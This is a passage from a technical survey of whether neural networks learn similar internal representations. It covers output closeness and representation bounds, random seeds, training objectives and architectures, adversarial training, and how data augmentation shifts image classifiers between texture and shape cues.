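Real image networks only partly matched the theory. When Shi and colleagues trained networks on 250,000 CIFAR-like images with weight decay, both neighbours and distances matched in all 96 pairs of networks. Without weight decay, neighbours still matched in all 96 pairs, contrary to the team's prediction. In a follow-up experiment, distances matched in only 5 of 96 pairs, but 95 would have passed if the tolerance had been 7.8% looser. The stretching of distances was therefore real but small, and it left the nearest neighbours mostly unchanged.

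This freedom probably explains only part of what Mehrer and colleagues found. Their networks used weak weight decay, and the representations still diverged. Deep nonlinear networks can also differ in ways that no matrix V could undo.

### Equal and nearly equal outputs

A known theorem applies to models that give answer y to input x with probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last representation of the input and g(y) is a vector of output weights for that answer. Most classifiers and next-token language models have this form. Suppose two such models have representations of the same size and assign exactly the same probability to every answer for every input. If the output weight vectors of one model span its whole space, the two models' representations f(x) differ only by an invertible linear map. CCA ignores such maps, so it would score the representations as identical.

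Separate training runs never match exactly, so Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether nearly equal outputs are enough. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(y|x) · log [ p(y|x) / p′(y|x) ],

summed over the answers y and averaged over inputs. It is zero when the two models' probabilities p and p′ are the same. They prove that a KL divergence as small as one likes is compatible with representations that no linear map can bring close together.

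Their proof builds such a pair. In the first model, the inputs form clusters around a circle, one for each answer, and each cluster points towards its own answer's vector g(y). The second model has the same clusters in a different order, and the answer vectors are reordered to match. Both models give the same top answer to every input. Lengthening all the answer vectors makes both models more confident, which leaves less probability for the answers on which they differ. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The representations did not change, and their mean canonical correlation (the average of the unsquared CCA correlations) never rose above 0.001.

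KL divergence can miss such a difference. Suppose one model gives a picture a 99.99% probability of being a truck, 0.009% of being an automobile and 0.001% of being a ship, and another model swaps the last two figures. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0002. But the first model assigns automobile nine times the probability of ship and the second does the reverse, which can correspond to quite different positions for the truck cluster.

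Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a last representation of only two numbers. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is evidence that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. The runs' outputs were not nearly equal, however, with a KL divergence of about 1.13. The order of the ten clusters around a circle also matters much more in two dimensions than it would in a network of ordinary width.

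A stricter distance between outputs does give a guarantee. The log-likelihood variance distance compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so that a disagreement about an unlikely answer counts as much as one about a likely answer. Its main component is the largest value, over the answers y, of the standard deviation across inputs of

log p(y|x) / s − log p′(y|x) / s′,

where s and s′ put the two models on a common scale. If the whole distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most 2Mε, after a suitable linear map of each. The guarantee is demanding. With two dimensions it says nothing unless ε is below 0.25, and the distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55. With 1,000 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.0005.

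In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved a similar guarantee for a simpler quantity, the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance d only if no answer's probability falls below some minimum τ, in which case

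d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of KL is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. The difference also showed up in training, where networks trained to imitate a teacher network's logits kept more of the teacher's linear structure than networks trained to minimise the KL divergence from it.

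Classifiers and language models usually train on a loss closely tied to KL divergence, so low loss alone does not make two runs learn the same representation. If runs with different seeds do converge, the cause must be something else, such as the training procedure or, as tests on small networks suggested, greater width.

### Language models from different seeds

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. It used Pythia, a family of openly released language models, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights with five seeds each, and compared predictions at 4,662 positions in a text collection throughout training. The results concern the models' outputs, not their internal representations. The divergence between seeds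 went through four phases.

| Training steps | Distance between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | to use the context |
| from 2,000 | falls slowly, faster in larger models | to make better use of earlier text |

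Prediction error fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs' predictions were getting closer to real text while moving away from each other. The larger models later converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions converged for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of", but remained more variable for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the runs finished further apart than before training. A test of grammatical judgements produced broadly the same phases.

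The representations of the 410-million-parameter Pythia models appear fairly stable across seeds. Shi and colleagues gave four pairs of these models, differing in seed, between 256 and 16,384 image captions and measured how many of each caption's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. A larger set contains more captions that are almost as close as those ten, so sharing the same neighbours requires a finer match. As the set grew, the overlap between seeds barely changed, whereas the overlap between vision and language models fell steeply.

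*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of the seed on the same scale as other differences between models. It estimates KL divergences from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts. The figures for fine-tuning, compression and the last two rows are medians.

| Difference between the two models | KL divergence (bits per byte of text) |
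|---|---|
| Random seed (Pythia, 410 million weights) | about 0.1 |
| Size (Pythia, 410 million to 6.9 billion weights) | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after compression to 8-bit weights | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

By this measure, seeds account for only a small part of the difference between typical language models. The figure of 0.1 may be somewhat too low, because Kishino and colleagues left out two of the nine available seeds after finding sudden jumps in their training loss. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of those two among their five seeds, so their largest models may look further apart than runs that trained smoothly would. Because KL gives very little weight to unlikely tokens, a low KL does not limit how far apart the representations can be.

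## Does a different objective or architecture produce a different representation?

Any effect of the objective or architecture is in addition to the differences between networks trained from different random seeds. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers train the same architecture on the same images and change only what it has to predict. Surveys of released models cover many more cases, but their objectives, architectures and training data tend to vary together.

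### The same images, different tasks

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained copies of two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, each to name the shape, the texture or the colour, on pictures in which these properties varied independently. They compared the networks' upper layers using RSA.

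Pairs of networks that had learned to name shapes had an average similarity of 0.624, and pairs that had learned textures averaged 0.408. Networks that had learned different tasks were much less alike, and resembled untrained networks more than they resembled each other. Switching the architecture between AlexNet and ResNet-50 affected similarity much less than switching the task.

Tests with linear classifiers suggest why. The classifiers could read all three properties better than chance even from an untrained network. Training made the target property easier to read and the other two harder, although some information about them remained. Networks trained on shape and on colour therefore each suppress some of the information that the other emphasises.

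The low score for texture networks is also informative because two untrained networks scored 0.619. Texture was the hardest property to read from an untrained network, and Hermann and Lampinen argue that hard tasks leave more room for different solutions. They illustrate this with XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on. A network can compute XOR with two hidden neurons in at least two ways.

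| Inputs | Correct answer | Network 1: (both on, at least one on) | Network 2: (only first on, only second on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Network 1 subtracts its first number from its second to get the answer, while Network 2 adds its two numbers. Both are always right, but Network 1 puts the two middle rows at the same point and the first and last rows farthest apart, and Network 2 does the reverse. With straight-line distances, the RSA correlation between them is about −0.79. Their CKA, which cannot be negative, is 0.2.

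Trained networks rarely differ this much. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a wide layer contains some neurons from each solution, which raises the similarity scores. In their experiments with small networks, those that relied on an XOR property still resembled each other much less than those that relied on an easy property, which a single linear layer could extract. A network trained to report both properties scored as very similar to one trained with a fully reliable easy property. A high similarity score can therefore come mostly from the easy features that two models share, so it is weak evidence that they also share the hard ones.

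In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the task had much less effect. They used a 3D graphics engine to render single objects from 117 categories in random positions and poses against random backgrounds. Using the same images and architecture, they trained some networks to name the object's category and others to estimate its distance from the camera, its position in the image or its rotation.

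These networks were very similar through most of their layers, as measured by CKA on 2,000 new images. Networks with different targets were often at least as similar as networks with the same target but different seeds. The networks diverged only near the output, and those that estimated rotation diverged the most. Xie and colleagues partly attribute the similarity to the variety in the images. Distance, position, pose and category all varied, whichever of them a network had to predict, and the researchers' tests indicated that this variation led networks to also represent the properties they weren't trained to predict.

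The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Hermann and Lampinen examined only upper layers, which is where Xie and colleagues found differences. The tasks probably matter too. A network can classify an object's colour without representing its shape, but estimating the object's distance from its apparent size requires some information about what the object is. Different objectives may produce similar representations when they require much of the same information.

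### The same order, different distances

Two objectives can also use exactly the same information and still produce different distances. Shi and colleagues prove this for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish related pairs of inputs from random pairs. The argument for the Platonic representation hypothesis assumes this kind of training. A related pair is typically two altered versions of one photograph, so the choice of alterations is part of the objective.

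In that argument, inner products matched the logarithm of how much more often two observations occur together than by chance. A common loss called InfoNCE has this effect. Another, the spectral contrastive loss, makes the inner products match that ratio itself, without the logarithm. Shi and colleagues analyse an idealised world with a finite number of inputs. When all vectors have length 1 and the amount of data grows without limit, the squared distances D in the two networks satisfy

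D_spectral = 2 (1 − e^(−D_InfoNCE / 2t)),

where t is a setting of InfoNCE called the temperature.

The right-hand side always increases with D_InfoNCE, so both networks put the distances in the same order. But it increases more slowly as D_InfoNCE grows, which compresses the long distances. Suppose t is 0.5 and the InfoNCE network places three inputs at squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from one another. The spectral network places them at 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The largest squared distance is four times the smallest in the InfoNCE network, but only 2.2 times the smallest in the spectral network. Every input keeps the same nearest neighbour, so mutual kNN is 1, but CKA is 0.97.

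Shi and colleagues prove the general result that, with enough data, the two networks almost certainly agree on the order of all distances, and therefore on every set of neighbours, while their CKA approaches a limit below 1. More data cannot close this gap, but using the same loss for both networks does. Lowering the temperature of InfoNCE multiplies all squared distances by the same factor, which does not change CKA.

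*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes this pattern. Its "Aristotelian representation hypothesis" is that models with different objectives, data and modalities converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them. The theorem shows one way this could happen.

Shi and colleagues tested the theorem under its own assumptions and found that it held only with enormous samples. They checked whether the two learners ranked all the distances among eight inputs in the same order. None of 96 pairs did so with up to 2²⁸ examples (about 270 million), but 94 did with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion). Ordinary image networks did not follow the prediction. After training on 500,000 small images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks differed even in which inputs were neighbours. Shi and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating one network's squared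 distances to the other's. Replacing the line with a curve, as the theorem requires, removed a median of only 15% of the remaining mismatch. Between released vision and language models, a curve explained almost nothing more than a line. The theorem shows that changing the objective can alter distances while preserving neighbours, but real models also differ in other ways.

### Relations among 64 vision models

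Most comparisons of released models use a single set of images, so they can't show whether two models that represent photographs of animals similarly also represent satellite images similarly. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 vision models and 23 datasets. They computed the linear CKA of every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated the pairs' scores on one dataset with their scores on another. The correlation measures whether the pairs that are more similar on one dataset are also more similar on the other, regardless of the overall level of similarity. For example, if three pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one dataset and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on another, the correlation is 1, even though every score is a third lower on the second dataset.

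The average correlation over all pairs of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. It depended mainly on the training objective. The models fell into three groups:

- Supervised models learn to predict an image's label.
- Self-supervised models learn without labels, by filling in missing parts of an image or matching two versions of it.
- Image-text models learn to match images with their captions.

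The relative similarities among self-supervised models were the most stable from one dataset to another, and those between image-text and supervised models were the least stable. Image-text models resembled one another most, whatever their architecture or training data, while self-supervised models were less alike even though their relative similarities were more stable.

Architecture made little difference. Relations were about equally stable among convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and among vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them. They were only slightly less stable between the two types. Model size had some effect, but less than the objective. Earlier work, including a 2021 study by Raghu and others, gave architecture and training data a central role in shaping representations, according to Ciernik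 and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because an architecture could change a model's representations in much the same way on every dataset.

Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions teach models particular categories, and that the resulting features carry over poorly to images without those categories. They also suggest that the layer they used for self-supervised models may be further from the models' final task. The effect of the objective is also hard to separate from that of the data, because only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, was supervised.

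Ciernik and colleagues also tested the claim that capable models develop similar representations. On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no two highly accurate models had very different ones. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, many pairs of accurate models had a low CKA. They conclude that whether the Platonic representation hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. There may be several ways to classify the images in a varied dataset, for example by their backgrounds, but there are probably fewer ways to tell one flower from another.

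### Transformers and state-space models

Language models allow a sharper test of the effect of architecture, because two very different designs now perform about equally well. A transformer processes each token by directly using all the earlier ones, an operation called attention. A state-space model such as Mamba instead compresses all the tokens so far into a fixed-size summary.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared transformers with state-space models using about 500,000 token representations from educational web pages. They matched the transformer Pythia with Mamba at 1.4 billion weights, and two Falcon models at 7 billion. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variance, while the state-space models spread their variance much more evenly. Attention appears to be the cause, since in Jamba2, which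 alternates attention and Mamba layers, the dominant direction grew stronger after each attention layer and weaker over the Mamba layers that followed.

CKA gives the most weight to directions with high variance, so the dominant direction would distort it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore first rescaled each model's representations to have equal variance in every direction across general text. Even then, CKA between Pythia and Mamba was low for general text. It was much higher among statements of a single kind of fact, such as people's occupations or the capitals of countries. The two models also shared many of each token's ten nearest neighbours at corresponding depths. Pythia's neighbourhoods matched Mamba's after about 4% of Pythia's training, but its overall geometry did not settle until about 25%.

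The unequal variance was the most visible difference between the two geometries, but it did not seem to affect how much information the models stored, at least for the facts tested. Simple classifiers restricted to the same number of dimensions identified these facts about equally well in both designs, and removing the directions with the most variance did similar damage in both.

Comparing individual features also suggests that different architectures learn similar representations. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It found that most features in a transformer had a similar feature in Mamba. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that Wang, Ge and colleagues compared small Mamba and Pythia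 models and scored each feature by its highest correlation with any feature of the other model. Both architectures also had similar mechanisms for continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, but Mamba stored information about a token only when it reached the next position.

Two language models can agree on which texts are neighbours without sharing a deep understanding of them. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 language models from five developers and found that layers at corresponding depths tended to agree on which texts were neighbours. In one example, layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours of a text about climbing, out of 2,047 candidates, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. But the shared neighbours had almost nothing to do with climbing, and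 many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

Part of the agreement between transformers also comes from the architecture itself. *Convergence Without Understanding* found higher CKA between untrained language models than between trained ones. Untrained models also shared more of their nearest neighbours, 59.2% on average compared with 43.5% for trained models.

### Adversarial training

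Some changes to the objective might make architecture matter less. One example is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. These are inputs with a small alteration, often invisible to people, that makes a model give the wrong answer. The resulting models are harder to fool, or more robust. In 2022, Jones and others reported that robust models had highly similar representations even if their architectures differed, whereas ordinary models did not.

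*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found something similar with another measure. It tested whether changes to an image that don't affect one model's representation also don't affect another's, comparing two ResNets and two VGGs. After ordinary training, the ResNets already had much in common with each other. After adversarial training, networks with different architectures also agreed closely.

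In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested how general the claim is by comparing models at up to five levels of robustness. They measured similarity with CKA, the Procrustes distance, neighbour overlap and a measure of topology. On the full ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness under all four measures. On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes and on CIFAR-10, only neighbour overlap rose significantly. The original finding therefore depended more on the dataset than on the use of CKA.

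They also tested whether models relied on the same parts of an image. They altered a picture of one thing, such as a dog, until a model represented it almost exactly as it represented a picture of another, such as a fish. The altered picture still looked like the dog if the model was ordinary, but it gained visible parts of the fish, such as fins, if the model was robust. When a second model processed the altered images, its representations agreed more closely with the first model's if both models were robust. This held on all three datasets.

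On ordinary images, robust models gave the same answer less often as their robustness increased, even though their representations on the full ImageNet grew more alike. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the answers more similar. Adversarial training can thus make different architectures' representations more alike, to a degree that depends on the data, but the models can still give different answers.

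### Which matters more?

Comparing the two factors directly requires models that vary in both but share their training data. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) collected 35 vision models trained only on ImageNet-1k, the standard image dataset with 1,000 classes. They sorted the models into families by architecture and objective, such as supervised convolutional networks and self-supervised transformers. For each similarity measure, they calculated d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A larger d′ means that the measure separates the families more clearly.

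| Measure | What it compares | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | inner products between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | individual neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | overall shape, after rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | how well a linear map predicts one model from the other | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | correlated combinations of neurons, weighted by importance | 1.55 |
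| SVCCA | correlated combinations of neurons, after removing minor directions | 1.02 |

The families differ clearly in geometry, even though they were trained on the same data. They differ much less in what a linear map can recover. This may be because objective and architecture affect how a model arranges information more than which information it holds. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this is the reason or whether the flexible measures are poor at detecting differences. The second explanation is plausible for the measures based on CCA, which are weak on wide layers.

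Whether architecture or training objective produced the families again depended on the measure. RSA alone divided the models roughly into convolutional networks and transformers. When Wu and colleagues combined all the measures, the self-supervised models formed one group regardless of architecture, and self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets. The supervised models still split by architecture.

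Two other comparisons of vision models disagree on whether objective or architecture matters more. *MOSAIC* (2026) compared six groups of models for microscope images of tissue, using seven measures. Models with the same objective were more alike in every group and under every measure, by 0.076 on average, while a shared architecture had a smaller and less consistent effect. In one of its datasets, the only supervised model was also the only purely convolutional one, so the two factors are hard to separate there. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) instead found that architecture was the best predictor of similarity under both CKA and Procrustes. Its transformers formed a tight cluster even though they included supervised, self-supervised and image-text models. These were released models with different training data, so the comparison is less controlled than that of Wu and colleagues. *Similarity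 of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared behaviour, measuring how often adversarial examples made for one image model also fool another. Changing the architecture had a larger effect than changing the initial weights or settings such as the learning rate.

For vision models, the objective probably matters more than the architecture overall. It had the larger effect in Hermann and Lampinen's controlled experiments under RSA and in *MOSAIC* under all seven measures. It also had the larger effect on the stability of the similarities that Ciernik and colleagues measured with CKA. Architecture can still have the larger effect under RSA, CKA or Procrustes when the models are a mixed collection, and neither factor shows a strong effect under CCA.

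Researchers have tested the effect of the objective less in language models, because most of these models learn to predict the next token. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compared such models with diffusion language models, which learn to restore a whole damaged text at once. The diffusion models' representations depended less on the most recent tokens, and in the early layers the tokens of a text had more similar vectors. This suggests that the objective matters in language models too, although its effect is hard to separate from those of architecture and initial weights. Architecture clearly affects the overall geometry of language models, as the comparison of Pythia and Mamba under CKA showed. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that architecture predicted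 alignment better than the developer or the source of the training data did. Architecture has a much smaller effect under mutual kNN.

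## How does data augmentation change what an image classifier relies on?

Developers usually train image classifiers on randomly altered photographs, a practice called data augmentation. The training program may crop, flip or blur a photograph or shift its colours, choosing at random each time, but it keeps the label. Two classifiers with the same architecture, objective and photographs can therefore learn from different pictures. Developers use augmentation mainly to improve accuracy on new images, but it also affects which properties of an image the network relies on.

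A made-up classifier shows how. Suppose it should output 1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, and it has two cues, shape (x₁) and texture (x₂). In ordinary photographs both cues equal the correct answer. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any weights that add up to 1 are perfect, whether they are 0.4 and 0.6 or 1 and 0. Now suppose the training program adds random noise to the texture cue, with mean zero and variance σ². The average squared error becomes

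(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + σ²w₂²,

which is zero only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The photographs and labels are the same as before, but any reliance on texture now causes errors, so training removes it. Real alterations affect many cues at once, and it is often hard to predict which ones a network will stop using.

### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

To find out which cue real networks follow, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture point to different answers (CNNs are convolutional networks). They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. The 1,280 cue-conflict images combined objects and textures from 16 categories. In 80 of them the shape and texture belonged to the same category, which leaves 1,200 for the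 score:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network's answer matches the shape in 150 images, the texture in 600 and neither in 450, its shape bias is 150/750, or 20%, because the measure excludes answers that match neither.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and were not told to prefer shape or texture. Their shape bias was 95.9%. Four networks trained on ImageNet scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. All four had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognise either cue on its own.

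One possible reason is that a network can classify ImageNet photographs without relying much on overall shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues therefore redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. The restricted network scored only 10.0% on these stylised images, while a ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0% and had a shape bias of 81%.

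The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images also had the right class among its five best guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, without any further training. The cues it had learned were therefore present in ordinary photographs, although the standard network made little use of them. The standard network, however, scored only 16.4% on stylised images. The network trained on stylised images coped better than the standard one with almost every distortion tested, but worse with blur.

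### Crops, blur and colour

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested augmentations that developers use more often than imitation paintings, which few train on. The standard ImageNet recipe takes random crops, some of which cover only 8% of a photograph. Such a crop may show a cat's fur but not its outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. Training on central crops instead raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%, and raised it for the three other architectures tested. Accuracy fell for all four, from 76.6% to 70.7% for ResNet-50.

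Changes to an image's appearance made networks rely less on texture. Random noise raised shape bias by 11.2 percentage points, colour distortion by 6.3 and blur by 5.7 when each was added on its own to the standard recipe. Rotating images by quarter turns made almost no difference. Each row of the next table adds one more change to a ResNet-50's training. The sketches are drawings of the ImageNet classes and contain little texture.

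| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + each alteration applied to 75% of images, not 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

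The effects of colour distortion, blur and noise on shape bias partly overlap, although Hermann and colleagues call them additive. Together they raised shape bias by 16.6 points, while their separate effects add up to 23.2.

The effect of augmentation can also be mistaken for an effect of the training objective. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that pairs altered versions of a photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels in the usual way. When Hermann and colleagues trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentations, the shape bias was 40.4%, so the augmentations probably account for the difference. This complicates comparisons of released models, because a new objective often comes with new augmentations. The objective does matter in some cases. AlexNet had a shape bias of 47.0% when trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated,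 compared with 29.8% when trained on labels.

Shape bias describes a network's answers, but the network's layers may contain information that those answers do not use. Hermann and colleagues froze two networks trained on ImageNet and trained linear classifiers on their inner layers to identify the shape or texture category of cue-conflict images. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%. Near the end of ResNet-50, they identified shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9%. They identified shape less accurately in the layers that followed, so part of the texture bias arises late in the network.

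In the layer before ResNet-50's output, an image's nearest neighbours still matched it in texture far more often than in shape. Hermann and colleagues compared each cue-conflict image with its five nearest neighbours, excluding images made from the same source pictures. Texture was the most common match for 60.5% of the images, and shape for only 4.3%. A texture-biased and a shape-biased network could therefore score low on mutual kNN even if a linear classifier could decode shape from both.

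### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original finding. It points out that the borrowed textures also contain colours and small shapes, such as pieces of an outline. The texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the image than the object does. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think of shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) offers some independent support for the objection about the background. It found that removing the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

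Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy people and networks retained. They cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping the edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. In the table, 100% would mean that the change did not reduce accuracy.

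| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 trained with the basic recipe kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but only 28% when images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

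The two tests can give different results for the same network because the cue-conflict test measures which cue has more influence when the two conflict, while the suppression test measures which cues the network needs to classify an image correctly. The made-up classifier has a weight of 0.4 on shape and 0.6 on texture. For a cat with an elephant's skin, the output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it "elephant" and its shape bias is 0%. For an ordinary cat, the output is 0.4 with the texture cue set to zero and 0.6 with the shape cue set to zero, so the classifier labels it "cat" both times.

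Local details also count differently in the two tests. If style transfer copies a small piece of outline along with the elephant's skin, an answer based on that piece counts as texture in the style-transfer test, but Burgert and colleagues would call it local shape.

The two changes were not equally severe, which weakens their comparison of 80% with 28%. In their own measurements, which used nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of an image's texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of its shape. Comparing people and networks on the same change is safer. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so that network still depended on texture more than people did. The fine shuffling also reduced its accuracy much more than people's. Both tests are therefore consistent with the view that networks trained with a basic recipe rely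 more than people do on small-scale detail, whether that detail is called texture or local shape.

The two ResNet-50s share an architecture and a training dataset, but the one trained with the modern recipe retained more than twice as much accuracy after fine shuffling. Stronger augmentation is a likely cause, as are longer training and other measures against overfitting. However, some augmentations blank out parts of an image, which resembles shuffling, so the network may have done better only because it was trained on similarly damaged images.

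Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, built a test from images that show only a shape or only a texture. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images and 0.49 on the new ones. They also note that a ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

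Kim and colleagues then compared 32 ResNet-50s with different training recipes. Augmentations that distort texture or mix images increased the preference for shape on the new test. Adversarial training did not, although it produced a large increase on the old test. These results only partly support the new test, because Kim and colleagues judged the test by whether each recipe had the effect they expected.

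### How far augmentation moves a representation

Shape bias and retained accuracy both concern a network's answers. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, measured the geometry directly. They trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations and compared how the finished networks represented the same 10,000 unaltered test images. Their measure is the Procrustes distance d between tables of size 1, expressed as an angle ρ:

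cos ρ = 1 − d²/2.

They call the set of all possible arrangements "shape space", where "shape" means the arrangement of the points, not the outlines of objects.

An experiment by He and colleagues added noise of varying strength to a square patch of each training image. They trained networks from three random seeds and compared the average distance between networks trained with and without the noise from the same seed to the average distance between networks trained the same way from different seeds. Weak noise changed the representation in the second-to-last layer about as much as a new seed did. Above a strength of roughly 0.2, the noise had the larger effect, both in a ResNet-18 and in a vision transformer. A difference between two lightly augmented networks may therefore be no larger than the difference produced by changing the seed.

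The movement was also orderly enough that a linear model could predict, from a network's representation of clean images, how much noise the network had been trained with, even for networks not used to fit the model. The ReSi test that used altered training inputs assumes that augmentation leaves a recognisable trace, and this result supports that assumption.

He and colleagues next trained ResNet-18s with eight different augmentations, including rotation, greyscale and random crops, at four strengths each. Each augmentation shifted the representation away from that of a network trained without augmentation, and they measured the angle between the directions of these shifts for each pair of augmentations. The angles ranged from about 60° to 81°. Two random directions in a space with about a million dimensions would almost certainly be close to 90° apart, so He and colleagues suggest that the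 augmentations have partly similar effects.

A simpler explanation may be that a weak augmentation acts much like a new seed. The original network and two networks trained with different weak augmentations would then all be about equally far from each other, forming an equilateral triangle with angles of 60° even if the two augmentations have nothing in common. Stronger augmentations with unrelated effects would widen the angle towards 90°. Angles between networks that differ only in seed would be a better baseline than random directions.

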